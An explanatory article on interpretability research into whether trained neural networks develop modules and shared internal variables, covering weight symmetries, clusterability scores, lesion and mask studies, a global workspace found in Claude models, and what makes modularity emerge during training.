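# Do trained neural networks develop modules and shared latent variables?

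## What a module and a shared latent variable are

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network does some task well, and nobody designs the resulting arrangement. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, investigate whether a network divides into parts with separate jobs and whether separately trained networks develop the same internal variables. Analyzing even one network is slow, and the findings apply to other networks only if their insides are similar.

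### Layers, representations and features

The units stand in layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a number, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The multipliers are the network's weights, and the number a unit puts out for a given input is its activation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce a deep learning system to four ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, an objective that measures error, and a learning rule. In its plainest form the rule is

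$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for a small step size. Every step moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. The starting weights are random as well. The seed, a number that the experimenter picks, fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so two training runs with different seeds take different paths through the same material.

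A latent variable is a quantity that the input does not give directly but that helps predict it. For example, if a network receives the moves of a board game as a list of symbols and has to predict the next move, the position on the board is a latent variable. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position. A network that tracks the position should encode it similarly for all of these orders, but a network that relies on statistics of the last few moves need not.

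The representation of an input at some layer is the list of activations that the layer produces for it, or equivalently a point in a space with one axis per unit. The word can also mean the map from inputs to such points. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for one property of the input, for instance "there is a black piece on this square". The direction may or may not lie along a single unit's axis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also describes a clean car detector whose signal the next layer spreads over several units that mostly detect dogs. The essay calls this superposition, meaning that the layer stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap.

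A latent variable belongs to the data, unlike a feature, which belongs to a network. A latent variable is shared when networks from separate training runs each represent it. Much of the difficulty in defining "shared" is deciding how similar those representations have to be.

### Structural and functional modules

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) say of modularity that "everyone agrees that it's important, but nobody can say exactly what it means". Researchers use the term in at least two ways. A structural module is a group of units more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network. A functional module is a part of the network that does one identifiable sub-task, which a researcher shows by removing or isolating that part.

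Function is the harder of the two to define. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats it as a matter of degree. A system shows functional specialization if a given function consistently uses only one component, and it counts as modular if that specialization is very pronounced. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) draws four criteria from Fodor's work, and a part can meet some without meeting all. A module carries out only a sub-function of the whole, responds only to certain kinds of input, can break without harming the other modules, and has limited access to information outside itself.

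Their 2021 experiment shows structure without function in about the smallest setting that allows it. They built a network from two halves of 100 units each and gave each half its own image of a handwritten digit. The whole network had to return one digit or the other, depending on whether the two were both odd or both even, or one of each. The halves could therefore divide the work almost completely: each recognizes its own digit and passes a single bit, odd or even, to the other. Béna and Goodman then varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually exist. The usual score for structural modularity, $Q$, measures how far the connections fall inside groups beyond what random rewiring would give, and for this network it comes to

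$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

The structural measure runs from 0 for full cross-wiring to 0.5 for two disconnected halves. One measure of function was how well each half could identify its own digit compared with the other half's digit, after only a small readout was retrained.

At $Q = 0.35$, which by the formula leaves roughly 18% of the cross-connections, the halves showed little or no specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, where fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remain. The 2025 version, with 25 units per half, also showed only weak specialization at $Q$ values above 0.4. These are toy networks with the division built in by hand, so the thresholds should not be applied to large models, but they are enough to show that clustered wiring doesn't always mean divided labor.

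Conversely, units can form a functional module without being a module by wiring. In a strictly feedforward network, units in the same layer have no connections to one another. Suppose ten units in one layer of the game network encode the top-left corner of the board, and deleting them spoils predictions about that corner and nothing else. These units form a functional module even though all their connections lead outside the group.

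### Why weights do not compare number by number

The obvious way to check whether two training runs built the same thing is to line up their weights and subtract. This fails even for networks that compute exactly the same function. Take two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with no ReLU for the moment:

| Network | Hidden units | Outputs | Hidden activations for input (3, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
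| A | $h_1 = x_1$, $h_2 = x_2$ | $y_1 = 2h_1$, $y_2 = 3h_2$ | (3, 1) | (6, 3) |
| B | $h_1 = x_2$, $h_2 = x_1$ | $y_1 = 2h_2$, $y_2 = 3h_1$ | (1, 3) | (6, 3) |
| C | $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ | $y_1 = h_1 + h_2$, $y_2 = 1.5(h_1 - h_2)$ | (4, 2) | (6, 3) |

B is A with the hidden units swapped. C mixes the hidden units, and its next layer undoes the mixing. All three map every input $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(2x_1, 3x_2)$.

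The general rule for linear layers, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, set it out, is that any invertible matrix $g$ can go in between the weights $W_1$ of one layer and $W_2$ of the next:

$$(W_2 g^{-1})(g W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The constants of the first layer are multiplied by the same factor $g$. Network C uses the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). It also shows that wiring and function are only loosely related. Network A consists of two separate channels, while in C every input reaches every hidden unit and every hidden unit reaches both outputs. Deleting one hidden unit of C damages both outputs. Deleting the direction $h_1 + h_2$ destroys the first output and leaves the second intact, so the labor is still divided, but between directions rather than individual units.

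A ReLU between the layers prevents free mixing. For the input (1, 3), the hidden activations of C are (4, −2). The ReLU turns the −2 into 0, and the output becomes (4, 6), while A still gives (2, 9). Units can still be swapped without changing the output, because the ReLU treats all units alike. They can also be rescaled, by multiplying everything coming into a unit by a positive number and dividing everything going out by the same number. With the activation function tanh, one can flip signs instead. These nonlinear functions act on each unit separately, which is a reason to suspect that the axes of single units are privileged, meaning that each has a meaning of its own. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, still allow some free mixing. Their attention step multiplies "query" vectors by "key" vectors, and Zhao and colleagues note that any invertible change to the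 queries can be cancelled in the keys.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts at least $n_1! \times \cdots \times n_L!$ relabellings for a network with hidden layers of widths $n_1, \ldots, n_L$. A single layer of 100 units allows about $10^{158}$, so there is no reason to expect unit 17 of one training run to resemble unit 17 of another. For plain layered networks with generic weights, the only other symmetries that hold at every setting of the weights come from the activation function. But real training runs agree only approximately in what they compute, so two of them may also differ in ways that no relabelling explains.

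### Levels of sameness

Any claim that two networks are "the same" has to fix what must match. Roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Level | What has to match | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Outputs for the same inputs | Anything inside |
| Neighbor relations | Which inputs lie close to which in activation space | Exact distances and directions |
| Geometry or subspace | One representation turns into the other, or part of it, under a linear map | Which unit carries what |
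| Single units | Units pair off, and each pair responds to the same inputs | How earlier layers produce the responses |
| Algorithm | The steps and the intermediate results | The number and location of the parts that carry them out |

Networks A and C match at the first three levels. The mixing in C multiplies every distance between hidden activations by $\sqrt{2}$, so each activation keeps the same nearest neighbors. But no unit in C responds the way any unit in A does.

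The levels also do not nest neatly. A linear match is higher in the table than matching neighbors, but does not guarantee them. If we add a third hidden unit to network A that carries $100x_1$ and has no effect on the output, behavior is unchanged, and the old and new representations are linear functions of each other. But of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), the one nearest to (0, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), because the new unit's value differs by 100 between (0, 0) and (1, 0).

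Olah and colleagues note that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate highly across images yet be importantly different features. An algorithm can also recur in different models without the same parts. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the algorithms for particular tasks and the types of component involved tend to reappear in language models of different sizes, although the number of components grows with the model. Identifying "the same" part in two models also requires choosing how to match them. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, observes that the index of an attention head (one of several parallel units of attention in a layer) is arbitrary while its layer is not, so one might match heads by depth or by their relations to other heads.

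### Four hypotheses about convergence

The oldest of the four positions here concerns features and circuits, a circuit being a set of features and the weights that link them. Olah and colleagues' universality claim is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, since it consisted of a few low-level visual features, such as curve detectors, found in several image classifiers. In their view, full support would require finding matching features across several layers of many models and showing that the same weights connect them; correlated units alone would not be enough. Researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held in its strongest form, but would have to pick a few socially important models to study if it were mostly false.

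Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from the world rather than from networks. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself holds all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
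- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's simplest illustration is a gear. It contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict how the gearbox behaves. He regards the first two parts as empirical and the third as more a matter of proving theorems, such as the later theorem on natural latents. His interest comes from AI alignment. Human values concern things like trees and other people rather than quantum states, so it would help a great deal if a machine learner arrived at those same concepts without being told to.

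In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained with different objectives, data and even kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They treat images and texts as projections of one underlying world, so a learner that models either well enough also ends up modelling that world. They compare representations through a kernel, the table of similarities $\langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$ that a network assigns to pairs of inputs, and in their experiments they use nearest neighbors. The evidence therefore sits low in the table of levels. Their hypothesis goes further than the "Anna Karenina scenario" of Bansal and colleagues, in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way, by adding that this common way reflects the statistics of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions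 that addition. On a modest reading, the hypothesis concerns a shared model of whatever structure generates the observations. Reading it as a claim that networks recover reality itself requires a further criterion for what a representation is about, which the hypothesis does not yet supply. How far the convergence extends is also open, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post of May 2026, makes the most recent and the weakest claim, using a model from biology. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to move fast through water, but the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same sea, look nothing like them. Learners likewise converge when they have similar data and similar training pressures, and the agreement may break when the architecture, the data or the pressure changes. The post's example is an image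 classifier that agrees with people about apples until someone adds a barely visible pattern to the picture, which makes it classify the apple as a toaster. Classifiers that have to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same picture are much closer to human vision. Learners trained on pictures from the internet thus seem to converge on human-like visual categories, but only under a constraint of that sort.

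Most of the evidence for the natural and Platonic hypotheses fits this weaker one equally well. Agreement between two similar learners may reflect a feature of the world or only a feature of learners like them, and testing more similar pairs won't show which. Varying the architecture, the data and the training pressure separately would be more informative. The post uses moral concepts to show why this matters. A model's concept of "good" might match the human one in ordinary cases but diverge from it under strong optimization. A commenter defends the stronger view by narrowing the relevant pressures to accurate prediction and economy of time and memory. If these are enough for convergence, the natural abstraction hypothesis still applies to nearly every learner, but if more is needed, it loses most of its appeal.

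## Finding modules in trained networks

Researchers can look for structural modules using only a network's weights, but finding functional modules requires experiments on the network's behavior. They have done both, mostly on small image classifiers, and the results only partly match.

### Scoring the wiring

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues first turn the network into a graph. Each unit is a node, and each connection between units in neighboring layers is an edge. The edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel, the full set of responses from one filter.

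They then need a score for any division of the graph into groups. The degree $d_i$ of a unit is the sum of its edge weights, the volume $\operatorname{vol}(X)$ of a group is the sum of its units' degrees, and $W(X, \bar{X})$ is the total weight of the edges that lead out of the group. The normalized cut, or n-cut, of a division into $k$ groups is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \ldots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.$$

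Each term is the share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, so a low score means well-separated groups.

In a network of four units, A, B, C and D, edges of weight 1 join A to B and C to D, and an edge of weight 0.1 joins B to C. The degrees are 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1. The split into {A, B} and {C, D} cuts only the edge between B and C, and both groups have volume 2.1, so the n-cut is 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1, or about 0.095. The split into {A, C} and {B, D} cuts all three edges and scores 2.1/2.1 + 2.1/2.1 = 2, the worst possible score for two groups. Separating A from the other three cuts only one edge but still scores 1/1 + 1/3.2, or about 1.31, because all of A's weight leads out of its group. Dividing by volume thus prevents a split from scoring low merely because it separates one unit from the rest.

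The networks in the study have well over a thousand units, far too many to try every split. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good one approximately. If $A$ is the table of edge weights and $D$ the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal, the algorithm computes the eigenvectors of

$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A).$$

An eigenvector assigns one number to every unit, and its eigenvalue is low when strongly connected units receive similar numbers. The algorithm keeps the $k$ eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, which gives each unit $k$ coordinates, and then groups units whose coordinates are close together. For the four units above, the first eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't separate the units. The second is (1, 0.91, −0.91, −1), with eigenvalue 1/11, and its signs are enough to split the units correctly.

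Any uneven set of weights clusters to some degree, however it is arranged, so a low n-cut alone doesn't show that training arranged the weights into groups. Filan and colleagues therefore finish by comparing the network with 50 shuffled copies. They make each copy by randomly permuting the weights within each layer, then cluster it and compute its n-cut. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 copies has more group structure than its weights would produce by chance (p < 0.02). All the main results use 12 clusters.

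### Which networks beat their shuffles

The basic test networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and classified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Some of them went through a second phase of training with pruning, which removes weak connections step by step until 90% are gone. Some used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Others had a penalty on large weights, either on their absolute size (L1) or on their squares (L2). Filan and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, including a mid-sized one of the VGG family on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. A selection of their results, with five training runs per row:

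| Network and data | Training | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layers, MNIST | Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain layers, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain layers, MNIST | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain layers, MNIST | Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
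| Small convolutional, MNIST | L2, no pruning | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Plain layered networks trained without a weight penalty were more clustered than their shuffled versions every time, and dropout increased the difference. Results for convolutional networks were much less consistent. With pruning alone, both kinds of convolutional network were less clustered than their shuffled versions, and the VGG networks were more clustered only with both pruning and dropout. Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All six scored lower than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but sometimes by very little. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185.

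The size of the effect matters more here than the p-values. Dividing an n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of edge weight that leaves a cluster. Among the plain networks in the table, the pruned MNIST networks with dropout had the widest gap from their shuffles. Their share is about 70%, against 77% for the shuffles and about 86% for networks before training, so most of the edge weight still runs between clusters. The pruned networks gave similar results with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but with 2 clusters none of the 40 networks tested was more clusterable than its shuffles.

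An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 4 clusters and 320 shuffles and reported the dropout effect as a surprise. One might expect dropout to spread connections out, since a unit that relies on only a few others will often lose them. The paper also tested whether training updates produce clusters regardless of what the network learns, using 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, far too many for the networks to memorize. Before pruning, the n-cut was unchanged from the start of training, and after pruning it matched that of the shuffles. The paper concluded that SGD alone does not appear to raise clusterability. (The optimizer was Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.) With only 3,000 noise images, networks trained without dropout memorized all the labels, and after pruning all ten were more clusterable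 than every shuffle.

So clusters appear when a network learns something. But random labels have no sub-tasks for separate groups of units to take on, so the memorization result weakens the case that the clusters reflect a division of labor. Two further experiments by Filan and colleagues gave mixed evidence. In one, each input contained two squeezed digits side by side. When the digits differed and the label was the last digit of their sum, a network could process the halves separately before combining them. These networks were more clustered than their shuffled versions, by a wider margin than networks that saw the same digit twice. In the other experiment, networks learned from a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines to count. If each group of units specialized in one kind of picture, the mixture should have produced more clustering than either set alone, but the n-cut fell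 between the values for the two sets.

### Lesions and masks

The most direct way to test a cluster's function is to ablate it, or silence its units, and measure the damage. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* did this for a Fashion-MNIST network divided into 10 clusters, ablating the part of a cluster within one layer at a time. A part counted as important if it held at least 5% of the layer's units and if silencing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than silencing any of 100 random sets of the same size in that layer. Some parts met these criteria, but many others were too small or made no practical difference.

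The experimenters then silenced important parts in pairs. If silencing an early part X did no further harm once a later part Y was silenced, X probably sent its information through Y, since any other route would have shown up as extra damage. This gave a rough map of which parts feed which. As the experimenters stress, the map does not show what any part does, because overall accuracy on ten classes of clothing can fall for many reasons. Testing for functional modules requires choosing a sub-task in advance.

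One way to find modules in a trained network is to learn a mask over its weights. The experimenter freezes the network and attaches a switch to each weight, which either keeps the weight or sets it to zero. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, so that the remaining weights perform a chosen sub-task, with a penalty for every weight kept. Ordinary gradient descent can't adjust on/off switches directly, so in practice the training adjusts the probability that each switch is on and samples the switches from those probabilities. The result is a small subnetwork that can do the sub-task using the original weights.

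Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used such masks to test for two properties. A network specializes if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses if it uses the same weights each time it needs the same function. The networks they examined tended to specialize but failed to reuse. In their simplest case, which required adding two separate pairs of numbers, the trained networks largely learned addition separately for each pair, even though one addition routine could have served both.

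Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, studied vision and language tasks that combine two sub-tasks. They trained a mask to isolate a subnetwork for one sub-task, then ran two tests. In the first, the subnetwork alone should perform that sub-task and do poorly on the other. In the second, the rest of the network should show the opposite pattern. Models often passed both tests, across several architectures. The second test is important because Ramanujan and colleagues had found that even networks with random weights contain subnetworks that classify images well, so finding a subnetwork that can do a job doesn't prove that the full network uses it for that job. Removing the subnetwork and seeing the matching ability disappear is much better evidence.

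These studies give mixed evidence of modules in small and mid-sized networks. The wiring is mildly clustered, and sub-tasks often use separable sets of weights, but a network may contain several copies of the same operation. Work from 2025 and 2026 examines this duplication and looks for modules in directions in activation space instead of sets of weights.

### Two networks that draw one skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call copying "fracture" and describe a second fault, "entanglement". A representation is fractured if the network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as when the units that change hair color in an image generator also change the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that training toward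 a fixed goal, typically with SGD, tends to produce both faults. In the terms of Csordás and colleagues, fracture is a failure to reuse, and entanglement is a failure to specialize. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has a single, separate mechanism for each concept.

The main example is a pair of small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns that pixel's color. Running the network on every pixel produces the full image, which shows everything the network can do. One can also plot the activation of any hidden unit at every pixel.

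The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks that produced them, adding units and connections over the generations. The resulting network draws a skull, which nobody had set out to make. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as ordinary layers without changing what it computes, gave that architecture fresh random weights, and trained it with SGD to reproduce the skull. The two images look identical.

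The hidden units of the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the SGD network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights to see how the image changed. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the face stays intact. In the SGD network, the changes distort the skull and nearly always break its symmetry. The same contrast appeared for two other Picbreeder images and in SGD networks that used only ReLU units.

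In network C from the previous section, a tidy division of labor was invisible in individual units because each unit carried a mixture. The SGD skull might likewise be orderly along other directions. Kumar and colleagues redrew its activations along their main directions of variation and also changed its weights along random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The disorder remained, so a simple mixing of axes is an unlikely explanation, though some more complicated rearrangement could still account for it.

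A network's internals matter even when its output is right, because they affect what the network can easily turn into. The weight changes show this, since the SGD network has no nearby variations that are still faces. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still differ after an intervention. The paper builds on the hypothesis but doesn't test it.

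The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because a network that learns a single image sees every possible input during training. It never has to predict a pixel it hasn't seen, so using one rule for both sides of the face wouldn't lower its error. Language models, by contrast, have far more possible inputs than they can memorize, so a shared rule saves capacity and improves their predictions on new text. Kumar and colleagues concede that a network trained on many skulls might learn to represent symmetry as a single fact, but they leave the experiment with two, four or eight skulls to future work.

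The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of SGD. Symmetry appeared in the evolved skull's ancestors long before anything like a face, and visitors kept choosing images with regularities they liked. The evolved network therefore inherited an order of learning that the SGD network never had. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the difference comes more from the fixed goal than from the optimizer. They cite an older experiment by Woolley and Stanley, in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets and produced larger networks than the originals.

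Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is mostly behavioral. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the same numbers counted chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that better coverage of the data could hide a fracture without repairing it. They may be right, but then correct answers can never count against the hypothesis, and only studies of internals can settle it. They cite a few such studies, which found that a network trained on the board game Othello and language models doing arithmetic rely partly on collections of narrow rules. The pair of skull networks shows that networks can behave identically but be organized very differently inside, and that ordinary training doesn't always produce the tidier organization. It doesn't establish how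 common fracture is in networks that learn from varied data.

### Expert groups and a shared workspace in language models

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for modules in the feed-forward blocks. They borrowed the idea of a mixture of experts, a design in which engineers divide a block into parts and only a few parts work on any input. The models they studied had no such division built in, so they sorted the neurons into groups after training. Neurons specialized in a particular function were concentrated in certain groups, and disturbing those groups significantly affected that function. The grouping also stabilized early in pretraining, before the roles of individual neurons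 did. Because a sorting procedure always returns groups, the main evidence for modules is the disturbance experiment. It supports functional specialization, but it doesn't show that a group that matters for one function is isolated from the others.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a different kind of division in Anthropic's Claude models. They investigated whether part of a language model's activity acts as a global workspace. The term comes from a neuroscience theory in which many specialized processors work in isolation and a shared workspace broadcasts a small selection of their results to all of them.

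To find candidates, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the activations at one layer alters what the model will put into words, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and word position $t$, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

averaged over all positions $t' \geq t$ in a thousand texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's own final step, which converts activations into scores for words, gives one direction per word in the vocabulary. The averaging picks out directions that generally dispose the model to mention a concept, as opposed to directions that happen to trigger a word in one sentence. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such sparse combinations the J-space. It accounts for less than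 10% of the variation in activations and carries meaningful content only in a band of layers, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

Swapping one of these directions for another changes the model's reasoning. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6, although neither word appears in the question or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

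The best evidence for a division comes from an experiment in which several tasks depended on the same fact, the language of a passage. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence planted in the text. The pattern held across eight passages. The model thus uses information about the passage's language through at least two routes, only one of which passes through the J-space.

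Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position gave similar results across 14 tasks. Performance barely fell on classifying sentiment and extracting answers from a text, but it dropped to near zero on two-step reasoning under the heaviest ablation. Alone, this would be weaker evidence, because almost any damage to a network hurts difficult tasks first. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't depend on the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. The Spanish experiment largely avoids both problems because it keeps the fact constant and changes only what the model has to do with it.

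The wiring partly fits the functional results. Feed-forward blocks amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small set of attention heads specializes in copying J-space directions between positions. When the researchers silenced the top 1% of these heads, the model reported a concept planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they silenced random heads.

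The J-space is therefore a functional part in the sense that disabling it leaves much of the rest intact. In other respects it is nearly the opposite of a classical module. Its directions share their units with everything else, and many components read from it and write to it, whereas one of Fodor's criteria for a module is limited access to outside information. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules with specific functions. Their method covers only concepts that correspond to single vocabulary items, so the real boundary may lie elsewhere. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, scrutinize the work from the perspective of neuroscience. They questioned Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while it was under way, and the report changed partly in response. Their scrutiny is a useful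 check on the interpretation, but an independent replication would have to repeat the swaps and ablations on models from other developers.

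## What makes modules form during training

Training a network on a task with separable parts doesn't by itself produce a network with separable parts, because solutions that mix the parts are far more common. Between two linear layers, for example, many transformations of the channels leave the outputs unchanged, but very few of them keep the channels separate. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that biologists' computer simulations of evolution also usually end in non-modular designs, which are more numerous than modular ones and usually fit the goal better. Even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because some new connection between them almost always raises its fitness.

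### Goals that change

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules form when the goal keeps changing but its sub-problems stay the same. They evolved logic circuits and periodically switched the goal. For example, the first goal might be to report whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W, and the next might replace the *and* with *or*. A circuit with a separate part for each comparison can adapt by changing a few connections, far fewer than a circuit that mixes all four inputs. In Kashtan and Alon's account, the population moves over many switches to a region of possible networks where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and this region seems to consist of modular networks. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, the evolved networks had one module for each sub-problem, and evolution rapidly rewired the links between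 modules after each switch.

Similarly, bacteria from changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones. This is only a correlation, and modules can also evolve without changing goals. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a scenario in which one set of genes must produce several patterns of activity under different conditions, and gain new patterns without losing the old ones. Modules help because they allow one pattern to change without affecting the others.

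Mutation and selection favor networks whose descendants adapt quickly. Gradient descent updates a single network to reduce only its current error, so being easy to adapt brings no direct advantage. Changing goals can still push a gradient-trained network toward separation. For example, suppose a network with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is first trained to output 1 for the input (1, 1). Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ achieve this, and gradient descent from zero stops at (0.5, 0.5), which mixes the inputs. If the goal then changes to an output of 1 for the input (1, −1), gradient descent moves the weights to (1, 0), which satisfy both goals, and the output no longer depends on $x_2$. Training on both examples at once leads to the same weights, so in this case the separation requires both goals but not switching between them.

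Variety also seems to be enough in at least one larger case. Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network (one that feeds its own activity back in at each time step) on multiple cognitive tasks, and specialized clusters of units formed without any constraint on the network's overall organization. They used lesions to test what the clusters did (cited in Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*).

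### A price on connections

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) proposed a simpler cause, which is that biological connections take resources to build and maintain, and modular networks need fewer of them. In their simulations, selection for both high performance and low connection cost produced significantly more modular networks than selection for performance alone. These networks also adapted faster, which Clune and colleagues treat as a by-product because the simulations did not select for it.

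This idea transfers easily to gradient training, where one can add a weight penalty to the error, but whether the penalty favors separation depends on its form. Suppose two hidden units carry $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a mixed version, they carry $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the next layer undoes the mixing. The squares of the incoming weights add up to 2 in both versions, so an L2 penalty doesn't favor either. Their absolute values add up to 2 in the separate version and 2.83 in the mixed one, so an L1 penalty favors separation.

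*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) compared these penalties in a network with three layers of 300 ReLU units. The network took two seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computed five results in separate blocks of outputs: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. After training, Shi and colleagues switched off each weight in turn and measured how much each result changed. For each calculation, they kept the weights with the largest effect, up to a quarter of those in each layer, then switched off the rest and checked which calculations still worked.

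Without a penalty, the selected subnetworks were large and only partly preserved their own calculations. A strong L1 penalty made them much smaller, and they performed almost as well as the full network. An L2 penalty of the same strength left larger subnetworks that performed worse. Shi and colleagues also scored how much each weight's importance was concentrated on a single calculation. In the deepest of the three blocks of weights, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty. With the strong L1 penalty, it was 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data and reached its final value of 0.883 after 5,000. The first block stayed much less specialized, possibly because its features are too correlated for the penalty to separate.

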